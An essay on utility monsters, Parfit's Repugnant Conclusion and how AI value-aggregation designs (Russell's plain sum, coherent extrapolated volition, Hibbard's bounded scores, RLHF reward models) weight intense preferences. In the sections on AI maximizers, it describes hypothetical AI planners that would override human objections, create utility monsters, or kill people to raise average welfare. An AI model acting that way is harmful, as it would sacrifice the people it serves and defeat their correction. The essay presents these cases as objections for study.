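# Utility monsters and unbounded welfare as objections to AI that maximizes summed utility

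## Nozick's utility monster and the arithmetic of a sum

A utility monster is an imagined being that gets so much more utility from each unit of resource than anyone else that maximizing total utility means giving it nearly everything. The philosopher Robert Nozick used such beings to object to utilitarianism in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the best act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare. Welfare is how well a life goes for the one living it, and philosophers disagree over whether it consists of pleasure, satisfied preferences or a longer list of goods.

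Nozick's objection applies to any AI that maximizes summed utility. Summing is an obvious way to build a machine that serves many people at once. The system estimates how good each option is for each individual, adds up the numbers and picks the option with the largest sum. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell offers "a simple utilitarian AI" that maximizes the sum of utilities for all of humanity as an example of how a machine could cope with people whose values differ.

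### Why a sum needs a common scale

A utility function gives each outcome a number for one individual, higher for outcomes the individual prefers. In the version that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the numbers also represent choices under risk. Suppose Ana most wants a holiday by the sea, which we assign a utility of 1, and least wants to stay at home, which we assign 0. If she is indifferent between a certain trip to the mountains and a gamble with a 70% chance of the sea and a 30% chance of home, the mountains have a utility of 0.7 for her.

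Ana's choices determine the 0.7 once the 0 and the 1 are set, but those two values are arbitrary. Multiplying all three numbers by 1,000 and adding 5 gives a new function (1,005, 705 and 5) that describes exactly the same choices. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) therefore conclude in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that the strength of a preference has meaning only relative to the same agent's other preferences.

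This does no harm until somebody adds. Let an AI plan one holiday for Ana and Ben, where Ben would most like to stay at home (1), would least like the sea (0) and puts the mountains halfway (0.5). The sums are 1 for the sea, 1.2 for the mountains and 1 for home, so the AI books the mountains. Now multiply Ben's numbers by ten. He would still make every choice he made before, yet the sums become 1, 5.7 and 10, and the two of them stay at home. Adding a constant to Ben's numbers, by contrast, changes nothing, because every option's total rises by the same amount. With a fixed group of people, then, the unit of each function matters to the result and the zero does not. (The zero starts to matter when the options differ in who exists, as in one of the cases below.)

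A sum therefore requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one individual gains more or less than another. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known formal argument for adding utilities. He showed that if society's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and respect unanimous individual preferences, social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. But as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out, Harsanyi does not identify the weights, and giving Ben a weight of ten has the same effect as multiplying his utilities by ten, so somebody has to choose. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes one such choice in a practical application. The method elicits each stakeholder's preferences as a vector of weights on features of an outcome and rescales every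 vector to the same length, which is itself an interpersonal comparison, made by convention. It then averages the vectors, which amounts to maximizing the sum of the rescaled utilities, and the average can serve as the objective for a policy that allocates donor hearts.

Some philosophers think this arbitrariness rules out the monster. Barta (2021), in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, quotes Daniel Hausman's view that utility differences are arbitrary, so no being could have "greater" gains than ours. Barta replies that people often have to act as though they could compare utilities to choose between options at all, and that engineers might one day build agents whose inner states can be inspected. If Hausman is right, there can be no utility monster, but a summing AI also has no meaningful sum to maximize, and its designer needs some other decision rule. A designer who keeps the sum has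 already accepted some way of comparing utilities, and has to accept whoever comes out ahead on it.

### The passage and two ways to read it

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* argues that respect for individual rights is the key standard for judging what a state does, and that only a minimal state is legitimate. Nozick treats rights as side constraints, which limit what one may do to a person no matter how much others would gain.

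Nozick introduces the utility monster while discussing animals. He considers a position he calls "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", on which one may sacrifice an animal when the total benefit exceeds the loss, but may not sacrifice a person for the benefit of others. A thoroughgoing utilitarian would drop the special treatment of people and let us inflict some suffering on a person to spare an animal slightly more. Nozick finds this far too permissive, even when the one spared is another person. He then imagines beings, which he calls utility monsters, whose "enormously greater gains in utility" would outweigh whatever other people lost by being sacrificed to them. Utilitarianism seems to require, unacceptably, that we "all be sacrificed in the monster's maw".

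Nozick reverses the example in the next sentence, which later writers quote much less. He supposes that people are "utility devourers" with respect to animals, always gaining more from each sacrificed animal than the animal loses. Even the mixed position would then have us sacrifice animals almost every time, which Nozick thinks makes them too subordinate to us. The objection therefore does not depend on an exotic creature, because humans may already be the monster in a sum that includes animals.

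The example reflects a wider objection to using one person for another's benefit. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, quote Nozick's remark that the person used gets no "overbalancing good from his sacrifice" and has only one life. They answer, on the utilitarian's behalf, that the beneficiaries also have only one life each, and that anyone who supports taxing the rich to help the needy already accepts costs to one person for the good of another. That answer works well for taxes but less well for the utility monster, because the costs fall on everybody else and the benefit goes to a being that already has almost everything.

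Nozick writes "gains" in the passage, which Shulman and Bostrom, and also Barta, misquote as "sums of utility". The difference matters a little. A gain is the change in a being's utility from one more unit of food or money, which economists call marginal utility. A sum suggests a level of utility, as if the monster had to be happier than everyone else, which it doesn't. If resources greatly relieved a being's dreadful pain without ever making its life good, it could gain more from each unit than any of us and still be the worst-off individual in the world.

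Even with the right word, people read the passage in two ways. On the more literal reading, the monster gains more than others do from the same unit of resources. *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?* (Ghatanathoah, 2012) instead describes a creature whose returns from resources never diminish. A being can have either property without the other.

### Dividing 100 units

Diminishing marginal utility is the usual reason utilitarians favour fairly equal shares. Each further unit of a resource adds less utility to the same individual, so a loaf does more good for someone with no bread than for someone with ten loaves. As Ghatanathoah explains, utilitarianism places no intrinsic value on equality and favours sharing because it raises the total. Diminishing marginal utility might seem to limit the monster's share too.

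Suppose 100 units of a resource are to be divided among ten people, who each get utility √x from x units, and one being who gets 10√x. All eleven have diminishing returns, and we accept that their utilities are on a common scale. The sum is largest when everyone has the same marginal utility, since otherwise moving a little of the resource to someone with a higher marginal utility would raise it. A person with a units has a marginal utility of 1/(2√a), and the being with m units has 10/(2√m). These are equal when √m = 10√a, or m = 100a. Since 10a + m = 100, each person gets about 0.91 units and the being gets about 90.9.

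With equal shares, everybody would get 9.09 units and total utility would be 60.3. The maximizing division raises the total to 104.9 but lowers each person's utility from 3.0 to 0.95. The being gets only ten times as much utility as a person from the same resources, but this division gives it a hundred times as many resources as each person.

If the being's returns do not diminish at all, so that its utility is 10x, its marginal utility is always 10. A person's marginal utility, 1/(2√a), is at least 10 only when a is at most 0.0025. Maximizing the sum therefore gives each person 0.0025 units and the being the remaining 99.975.

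A third being, with utility 0.1x, shows why the two readings differ. Its returns never diminish either, but they are low. Ordinary people gain more from an extra unit until each of them has 25, and the being receives resources only after that. With 100 units to divide among it and ten people, it gets nothing. Barta includes such beings among his "partial" monsters. The table shows the division among ten people and each kind of being, first with 100 units and then with 10,000.

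| The being's utility | Total units | The being gets | Each person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10√x | 100 | 90.9 | 0.91 |
| 10x | 100 | 99.975 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1x | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 10√x | 10,000 | 9,091 | 90.9 |
| 10x | 10,000 | 9,999.975 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1x | 10,000 | 9,750 | 25 |

With the 10√x being, growth helps everyone in proportion, so the people in the richer world are well off in absolute terms even though the being still has 91% of everything. With the 10x being, people gain nothing from growth. The 0.1x being, in the last row, gets nothing in the poor world but 97.5% of the rich one, so abundance may not make questions of distribution less pressing.

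How much the being takes also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If utility follows the logarithm of resources, returns diminish faster, and a being with ten times the ordinary coefficient gets 50 of the 100 units while each person gets 5. A being with a coefficient of 100 would again get 90.9 units. Diminishing marginal utility raises the advantage a being needs to take nearly everything, but it does not rule such a being out.

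Diminishing marginal *weight* is different from diminishing marginal utility, which is a fact about individuals. The hundredth loaf, for example, adds less to a person's life than the first. Diminishing marginal weight is a moral rule about how to count utility. Under this rule, raising one person's utility from 95 to 96 adds less to the social total than raising another's from 1 to 2, although each gains one unit. The figures above include diminishing marginal utility but not diminishing marginal weight. A planner who adopts this weighting is no longer maximizing the plain sum.

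### Parfit's reply, and his own monster

The most influential reply came from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. *Reasons and Persons* (1984) asks us to picture the world's billions on starvation rations while everything else goes to the monster. A small fraction of the monster's resources would relieve an enormous amount of misery, so this division could be best only if the monster's life were millions of times as good as that of anyone we know. Parfit asks us to think of the luckiest person we know and try to imagine a life a million times as much worth living. The gap would have to resemble the one between our best lives and those of barely conscious creatures such as oysters. He argues that we cannot imagine such a life "even in the dimmest way", and that this casts doubt on the example. He adds that if we could imagine it, we might begin to doubt our right to equality with so god-like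 a being.

The square-root example supports him, and suggests that "millions" is too low. Among eight billion ordinary people, a being with utility 10√x would get only about one part in 80 million of the resources, so it would not be a utility monster. To get 91% of the resources again, it would need a coefficient of about 283,000, and it would end up with about 80 billion times the utility of each ordinary person.

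Parfit took two positions on how much the utility monster proves. In 1984 he calls it a "deep impossibility", since it would require a major change in the laws of nature, but allows that even such a case "may provide a partial test for our moral principles". Two years later, in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) says that we cannot test a principle with a case we cannot even imagine. The earlier, weaker claim seems better. In *The Monstrous Conclusion*, Stroppa doubts that any law of nature stops a single individual from having arbitrarily great welfare, and argues that we need not picture any particular amount of goodness in one life to understand the claim that *no* amount would suffice.

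The reply also depends on there being a single monster. Suppose eight billion beings with utility 10√x live alongside eight billion people with utility √x, and there are ten units of resources per individual. Maximizing the sum gives each being 19.8 units and each person 0.2, so the beings get 99% of the total. Each being then has a utility of about 44, compared with 3.2 for an ordinary person with ten units. The beings' lives are therefore about fourteen times as good as an ordinary one, which does not require them to be godlike.

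Parfit compares a population A of ten billion people with excellent lives to a vast population Z whose members have lives barely worth living. In his 1986 essay, all they have is "muzak and potatoes". If each life in A scores 100, the total is one trillion. Two trillion lives in Z at 1 each total two trillion, so Z is better on the total view. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion, and he calls Z "another Utility Monster", whose greater sum comes from the number of lives rather than the quality of any one of them. We know roughly what a drab life is like, and we only have to suppose that there are very many. Critics have said that we cannot grasp such large numbers, but Parfit (2016) replies that this is not why most of us find the conclusion repugnant.

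Unlike in Nozick's case, nobody need lose anything in Z, because different people may exist in A and in Z. The result also now depends on where the scale's zero is set, which made no difference while the population was fixed. If the measurement was two points too high and the lives in Z are really at −1, the total for Z drops from two trillion to minus two trillion, while the total for A barely changes.

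Parfit concedes that we could not in practice choose Z, and a footnote in the 1986 essay gives part of the reason. Raising each person to the point where life begins to be worth living takes many resources, and these add nothing to the sum. Suppose that this takes one unit per person and that utility is the square root of what remains of each person's share. Ten people sharing 100 units equally have a utility of 3 each, or 30 in all. The sum is largest with fifty people at a utility of 1 each, or 50 in all, and falls beyond that. So with fixed resources a maximizer would not keep adding people indefinitely, though it would still prefer the fifty poorer lives to the ten richer ones. Parfit regards Z as merely "technically impossible", and a few different assumptions about resources would make it available.

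### When the maximizer is an AI

A person who sees that maximizing the sum would mean sacrificing everyone to the monster can still refuse to do it. Most people take their revulsion at the example as evidence against the theory, and Nozick expects the utilitarian to patch the view with a supplementary theory, which might then become the main one. An AI whose only rule is to maximize the sum counts revulsion only as a loss of utility to those who feel it, not as evidence against the rule. In the 100-unit example, moving from equal shares to the maximizing division raises the total by 44.6. If horror at the change lowers each of the ten people's utility by a further 3 units, the AI still makes the change, because the combined loss of 30 is smaller than the gain.

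Parfit's reply is also less reassuring when the agent is an AI. Whether anyone can imagine the monster's life affects how far to trust human intuition about it, but a summing AI doesn't rely on intuition. It acts on whatever welfare estimate its model produces. A capable system would also search a far wider range of options than a person would, including some that nobody has thought about. Barta observes that people may one day be able to create a utility monster, and that utilitarianism would then oblige them to do so. A sufficiently powerful AI would count creating one among the options it scores.

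*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers what a transformative AI might do if it became the "social planner" in a standard model of economic growth. An AI that maximizes total welfare arrives at the Repugnant Conclusion, in which the population is as large as possible and people's lives are barely worth living. An AI that maximizes average welfare would instead try to keep the population small, by means ranging from birth control to killing. Nozick raised a similar objection to maximizing average welfare in 1974, noting that it would let one person kill everyone else if doing so would make him ecstatic. The paper concludes that many people could fare badly even when the AI's goals agree with human goals in principle.

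All of this assumes an AI with a great deal of power and no rule besides maximizing the sum. A program that scores policies for allocating donor hearts, and leaves doctors to decide whether to use them, cannot give a country's resources to one individual. But power also makes ordinary mistakes more harmful, and the easiest one to make is measuring people's welfare in different units. Suppose that the eleventh individual in the 100-unit example is an ordinary person with utility √x, and that a faulty scale has multiplied that person's numbers by ten. The AI divides the resources exactly as before and gives this person 90.9 units. It calculates that this raises total utility from 60.3 under an equal split to 104.9, but the true total falls from 33.2 to 19.1.

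## Where strength of preference enters AI designs that combine many people's values

An AI maximizes the sum of people's utilities only if someone designs it to, and published designs differ in how much one person's strong preferences can affect the result. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a common view that an AI serving several people should maximize the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences, but this view doesn't specify what to add up. Stuart Russell's proposal uses a plain sum, so Nozick's objection applies to it in full. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition counts intensity without adding utilities, so a utility monster could block many actions but would have trouble getting resources directed to itself. Bill Hibbard's weighted average and present-day training from human feedback both limit how much any one person can contribute, so intensity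 alone doesn't make someone a utility monster. All four designs still leave other ways for a person to gain weight in the result.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would agree on wanting if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The proposal is usually called CEV. A volition in this sense can differ from a request. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his volition is for box B. The AI would work out each person's volition and act where these volitions cohere.

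Coherence rises as more people actively agree and falls as more people actively disagree. It also rises when people support their wishes "with stronger emotions or more settled philosophy". Numbers and strength therefore both count, and Yudkowsky says that a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%. (A muddled preference contradicts itself, like wanting a banana only until you have one.)

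If coherence were numbers multiplied by strength, the 10% could outweigh the 60% only if each of its members cared more than six times as much as each member of the 60%. One person could outweigh eight billion only by caring more than eight billion times as much as each of them. Yudkowsky gives no formula, admits that several of his quantities are ad hoc, and puts no ceiling on strength, so his definition does not exclude such a person.

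CEV's requirement for strong agreement would make it hard for a utility monster to get its way. A summing AI always acts on the highest total, however small the margin, whereas CEV acts only where there is strong agreement. If humanity's volition turns out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down. Yudkowsky also wants it to be easier to counter coherence than to create it, and he asks for more consensus before the AI steers humanity into a narrow slice of possible futures than before it steers away from one. A future in which one being has nearly everything is a very narrow slice, and almost everybody else would oppose it.

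The same imbalance in strength of preference might also let a being with strong enough wishes block things that billions of people mildly want. This could leave everyone else much worse off even if the being never received anything.

Extrapolation removes some intense preferences before they are counted. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred hates Steve and wants to murder him, but also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A wiser Fred would reject the wish to murder, so his extrapolated volition excludes it, however strongly he feels it now. This helps with intense preferences that come from ignorance or from impulses people disown, but not with those of a being that would still care enormously after any amount of reflection.

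Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, still lets a few people with a strong extrapolated preference counterbalance many with a weak one. For example, a small group that strongly objects to hurting animals should be able to prevent it, since most of humanity would hardly get huge amounts of utility from hurting them in a world with superintelligence. The account also keeps the rule about disagreement, so if people's volitions agree about not being killed by a runaway AI but scatter over pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the killing and leave the pizza alone.

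Nick Bostrom devised the "parliamentary model" for people unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory has limited influence, much of which can go to the decisions that matter most under that theory. Suppose the model is applied to people instead, and each person has 100 points to distribute. A vegan who puts 90 points on animal welfare outweighs 44 people who each put 2 points on the other side. But a utility monster that feels everything a thousand times as strongly as we do still has only 100 points, because this version measures the strength of a preference relative to the person's own other concerns.

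A parliament has its own weakness, which Yudkowsky acknowledged in a 2023 note, crediting Thomas Cederborg. In Bostrom's original version, the parties bargain knowing that if they fail to agree, a random member becomes dictator. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. With no agreement, an ordinary person expects 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. The 1% can therefore demand the whole future in return for doing no harm. Their bargaining power comes from how easily they can hurt others, even if they gain little themselves. Yudkowsky accepts this as more than sufficient reason not to start the bargaining from a random dictator.

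### Hibbard's average of scores between 0 and 1

CEV has never had an exact formula. In 2012, Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gave one for his own design in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. The design uses two agents. The first learns a model of the world that includes every human's values but takes no actions, and the second uses that model to act. To judge a possible future, the second agent shows it to a simulation of each person and asks for a score between 0 and 1. It then applies a function *f* to each score and averages the results over everyone on a list. *f* always increases, but less and less steeply, so raising a low score increases the average more than raising a high score by the same amount.

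The limits of 0 and 1 on each score are the main protection against a utility monster. Suppose there are 1,000 people and *f* is the base-2 logarithm of one plus the score, which fits Hibbard's description and runs from 0 to 1. One person can add at most 1 to the total, before averaging. Lowering the other 999 people's scores from 0.5 to 0.4 subtracts about 99, so the AI has no reason to make that trade, however ecstatic the one person would be.

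People can still gain influence by being hard to please. With the same function, raising a score from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.14, while raising one from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.07, so a person who is miserable in nearly every future has about twice as much influence as one who is content. How people use the scale probably matters more. Suppose one person reserves 0 for catastrophes and scores all realistic futures between 0.5 and 0.6, while another spreads the same futures over the whole range. The second person's preferences count for roughly ten times as much, even if both answer honestly. Hibbard says that he only assumes the limits put people on a common scale, because he lacks an unambiguous method.

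Hibbard has the designers list the humans who count at the moment the second agent starts, so that the agent can't raise its average by creating people who are easier to satisfy. The list also blocks the duty Barta saw in utilitarianism to create utility monsters. Hibbard considers updating the list later, with its existing members deciding by consensus who is human. A digital mind would then be added only if they agreed to call it human.

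Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, explains that he meant the function *f* to deal with the tyranny of the majority and with evil intentions, and that he justified it from John Rawls's theory of justice. The design was not a response to Nozick's utility monster. Hibbard calls *f* "a hack" and adds that there seem to be no good theoretical answers.

### Russell's plain sum

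Hibbard wrote that article because he saw his own ideas in *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019). Russell also wants machines that learn each person's preferences and have no purpose except to satisfy them. Hibbard bends and limits the scores, whereas Russell's starting point is to give everyone's preferences equal weight, "in other words, to maximize the sum of everyone's utilities". He calls this one plausible answer and works through the objections, including Nozick's.

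Russell thinks utility monsters can't be dismissed as merely theoretical. Like Nozick, he treats humans as utility monsters relative to other species (his examples are rats and bacteria), and if utility scales differ between species, they may differ between people. He considers saying "Tough luck!" and treating everyone as having the same scale even if they don't, for instance by giving immediate death a utility of 0 and a maximally happy life a utility of 1. That would replace the plain sum with something close to Hibbard's limits. He also suggests looking for evidence of how people's scales compare, either in dopamine levels or in what people would trade for a common currency such as five more minutes of waiting at an airport.

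Russell himself thinks that scales do differ, "but typically not by very large factors", and that machines can begin with broad assumptions and learn people's scales by observation. Whether differences of that size matter depends on the size of the group. As the earlier examples showed, a factor of ten is enough to dominate a group of eleven, but dominating eight billion people takes a factor of about 283,000. If Russell is right, humanity at large is safe from a human utility monster, but a household or a small company may not be. His claim also doesn't cover minds that aren't human.

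Broad assumptions also carry a risk. Suppose the machine assigns a 99% probability to Carol's scale being ordinary and a 1% probability to its being a thousand times larger. Her expected scale is then 10.99. If she shares the 100 units with ten people whose scales are known to be ordinary, and everyone has the square-root utility from before, maximizing the expected sum gives her about 92 units, although she is almost certainly like the others. The problem disappears if the machine is equally uncertain about all eleven people.

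The book also describes two ways a person's well-being can get extra weight regardless of how intense their preferences are. One is through other people's affection. Russell models Alice's utility as her own well-being plus a caring factor times Bob's well-being, and models Bob's utility the same way. If Alice is selfish and Bob's caring factor is 0.5, the sum counts Alice's well-being 1.5 times and Bob's once. Russell notes that Bob will typically end up with less well-being than Alice, though he may be happier overall because he cares about hers. By the same arithmetic, if a celebrity has a million admirers who each have a caring factor of 0.001, the celebrity's well-being gets a weight of 1,001.

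A person can also gain weight in the AI's combined objective by making more accurate predictions than others. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone has the same beliefs. Russell reports that when beliefs differ, each person's weight has to change over time in proportion to how well their beliefs match what happens. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gives rain an 80% chance while Bob gives it 20%. If it rains, her weight becomes four times his. After three independent forecasts that go the same way, it is 64 times his. Both would have accepted this rule in advance, since each expected their own forecasts to be more accurate.

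So Russell's design faces the objection, and he knows it. In *If We Succeed* (2022), the open research problems he lists for his approach still include how to make decisions that affect more than one person and how to compare different people's preferences.

### What training from human feedback adds up

The systems that people actually use are trained with a cruder procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators choose between two answers to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model that scores each answer with a single number, then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers while staying fairly close to its earlier behavior. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, notes that most of the methods it covers take only such pairwise choices as input. A choice is recorded the same way whether the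 annotator strongly preferred one answer or was almost indifferent.

Strength of preference enters only indirectly, through how consistently a person chooses one answer over another. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person with utilities *u*(A) and *u*(B) for answers A and B picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(*u*(A) − *u*(B)))). The larger the gap in utility, the more reliably the person picks the answer with the higher utility. The number β measures how closely choices follow utilities. When it is near 0, people choose almost at random.

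Suppose some users strongly prefer answer A, with a utility gap of 1, and the others mildly prefer B, with a gap of 0.1. A plain sum would give one strong user the same weight as ten mild ones. The table shows what happens when the answer people choose more often wins.

| β | Strong users pick A | Mild users pick B | One strong user counts as | Share of strong users A needs to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
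| 1 | 73.1% | 52.5% | 9.3 mild users | 9.8% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 62.2% | 4.0 mild users | 19.9% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 88.1% | 1.3 mild users | 43.2% |

At β = 1 the result is close to the plain sum, which would let A win with 9.1% of users. At β = 20 it is close to a majority vote. A person who always picks the preferred answer gives no sign of how much they prefer it, so more reliable choices can, surprisingly, be worse data about strength of preference. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) makes the same point about the limit in which choices become deterministic.

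A utility monster gains little extra influence here, because nobody can do more than pick the same answer every time. At β = 5, a user whose gap is a million instead of 1 picks A 100% of the time instead of 99.3%, and counts as 4.1 mild users instead of 4.0.

In the formula, only β multiplied by the gap affects the choices, so a person with twice the β looks exactly like a person with twice the feeling. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, says that annotators differ in consistency as well as in expertise, attention and values. With a mild gap of 0.1, an annotator with a β of 20 has about three times the influence of one with a β of 5, perhaps only because they read more carefully. Influence also depends on how many comparisons a person supplies, because the model is fitted to everyone's comparisons together. Someone who supplies 1,000 of 10,000 has a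 tenth of the say, whatever they feel.

Fitting a reward model to annotators' choices treats them all alike, though some may reflect no preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' responses range from stable preferences, to weak ones that depend on context, to answers given without any preference, and that the field does not yet have tools to tell them apart.

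#### The "mythical user"

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) write in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that when people disagree, the reward fitted to everyone's choices with one Bradley–Terry model represents the utilities of a single "mythical" user who best explains the data. Building on earlier work, they note that this user ranks answers by the share of comparisons each one wins, which voting theorists call the Borda score. RLHF therefore adds up wins, and utility affects the result only by making wins more likely.

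They measure the damage by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best possible policy's average utility to that of the policy training produces. If β is again 5, and 15% of users have strong preferences while 85% have mild ones, answer A has an average utility of 0.15 and B has 0.085. But A wins only 47% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores B higher. The ratio in this example is about 1.8.

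Some of this loss is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority has utility 1 for one special answer and 0 for the others, while the majority has a tiny utility for every answer except that one. They balance the groups so that every answer wins exactly half its comparisons. No method that has only one comparison per user can then identify the special answer, even though at β = 5 its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other. The minority gets too little because the data barely reflect the intensity of its preference. This is close to the opposite of Nozick's case, in which a utility monster gets too much because the sum includes all of its intensity.

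An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy that no rival would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. Its worst case is as good as any method can achieve, and at β = 5 it never does worse than that factor of 2.5. RLHF can do much worse, and the result sometimes favours a small group.

Consider an example modelled on one of their proofs. Suppose 97% of users give answer C a utility of 1, A 0.2 and B 0, while 3% give B a utility of 1 and the others 0. The original language model almost never produces C, and training must keep it close to that model, so the choice is between A and B. A's average utility is 0.194, more than six times B's 0.03. But if annotators saw A and B almost entirely in comparisons with C, then at β = 5, B would win 3.6% of those comparisons and A only 3.2%, because the 3% nearly always pick B over C, while the other users nearly always pick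 C over either A or B. The reward model would then rank B above A, and the trained model would mostly give everyone B. The 3% feel no more strongly about B than the majority feels about C, so this result comes from the choice of comparisons.

#### Putting intensity back, or avoiding the trade

Researchers have started trying to work around the missing information. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses how long annotators take to choose, on the theory that people decide faster when they feel more strongly. In some models, combining response times with choices makes it possible to recover the average preference of a mixed population. That would help the intense minority in the 15% example. It would also bring training closer to a true sum, so designers would have to decide how to treat someone whose measured preferences are far stronger than anyone else's,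 or someone who has learned to click quickly.

Brodkey and colleagues drop the assumption that everyone must get the same answers. A chatbot with user accounts can use information about its users to treat them differently. If half the users value only answer A and half value only answer B, any policy that treats all users alike has an average utility of 0.5, but one that gives each user the answer they value gets 1. Their method learns from one comparison per user and gives every group in a list the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, even if the groups overlap. It does better than that where a group's members share a favourite.

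They tested the new method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring welfare with held-out ratings. For the group that fared worst, the best single policy would have given 1.28 times the welfare that Nash learning gave, but only 1.08 times what the new method gave. Giving one person a better answer here takes nothing from the others, so nobody has to make a sacrifice for a utility monster. Nozick's case requires something scarce, like the 100 units, that one individual can have only if the others go without.

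## People with intense preferences, real or exaggerated

When people compete for something scarce, a summing AI has to infer how much each of them would gain from it, using what they say, what they pay, what risks they take or what happens in their bodies. Any of these signals can make an ordinary person look like a utility monster. Some people may actually feel things far more strongly than others, so a designer needs to know how large the real differences are and how easily people could fake them.

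### Signals of how much someone cares

One obvious signal of how strongly people prefer something is how much they would pay for it. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with a better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. The amounts capture differences in degree that ordinary comparisons leave out, such as how much worse a dangerous medical error is than a spelling mistake. Models trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than models trained on plain choices.

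How much people will pay also depends on how much they have. Suppose utility grows with the logarithm of money, and two people would each gain 0.01 units of utility from the last seat on a flight. The one with $10,000 would pay about $100 for it, and the one with $1 million would pay about $10,000. An AI that treats dollars as utility would estimate the millionaire's benefit as a hundred times larger. Whitfill and Slocum give annotators a fixed budget and suggest dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation. These steps reduce the effect of wealth, but they also hide any real difference in how strongly annotators feel overall. That does no harm in their setting, because they want to learn only the developer's preference, not to weigh people against each other.

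Measuring preferences by risky choices avoids the problem of wealth, but comparing people requires a shared reference point. Ana's gambles showed how much she liked the mountains compared with the sea, but not whether she liked them more than Ben did. Suppose the AI assumes that death is equally bad for everyone. Someone who would accept a 1 in 10 risk of death to reach a goal then seems to want it over a hundred times as much as someone who would accept a 1 in 1,000 risk. But the first person may be bad at judging odds, or may be in such despair that they place little value on staying alive, and the AI could mistake either for a utility monster.

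The simplest method is to ask people for a number, but this works only if they use numbers in the same way. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, tested whether 3,358 online workers did. The workers used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate both their own well-being and things that are the same for everybody, such as the darkness of a circle. Apart from random error, each person's ratings of these neutral items were close to everyone else's ratings shifted up or down and stretched or compressed, and each person's way of using the scale carried over to the questions about well-being.

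For a fixed group, the shift doesn't change which option has the highest sum, but the stretch gives a person extra weight, just as multiplying Ben's numbers by ten does. If everyone has the square-root utility from the 100-unit example, a person who uses twice as much of the scale as the others gets four times as many units as each of them. The habit also lasts. Nearly 90% of the variation in stretching persisted about seven weeks later.

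After Benjamin and colleagues corrected for scale use and random error, the variance in reported well-being fell by more than half, so much of the apparent difference between people came from those two sources rather than from how well their lives were going. Their correction works for averages and variances across a population. But an AI that sums utility needs estimates for individuals, and these are biased and noisy when based on only a few calibration questions.

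Even small irregularities in how people use a rating scale matter when summing utility, because a sum depends on relative sizes. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) replicated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers on well-being and checked what happens if a step from 3 to 4 doesn't mean quite the same as a step from 7 to 8. The directions of the effects were robust, but their relative sizes were unreliable.

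### How far people seem to differ

Pain research offers some of the clearest numbers on how much people's reports differ, because a laboratory can give everyone the same stimulus. In *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity and underlying fMRI* (2022), Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues applied heat of 48 °C to 101 healthy adolescents and adults. The participants' pain ratings ranged from 0.07 to the maximum of 10, with an average of 3.9. In *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* (2025), Zhang, Lu and colleagues pooled two datasets in which 399 people received laser pulses of the same energy. Each person's average rating fell between 0.8 and 9.9, with a mean of 4.5 across the group.

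If we take the ratings at face value, the most sensitive person in each study felt between two and three times as much pain as the average participant. In the 100-unit example, a factor of 2.5 would give that person 38 units, a large share but far from all of them. But a scale that stops at 10 can't register anyone who feels a hundred times as much as the average. We also can't infer from someone's sensitivity to a laser pulse how much they gain from food, money or a holiday.

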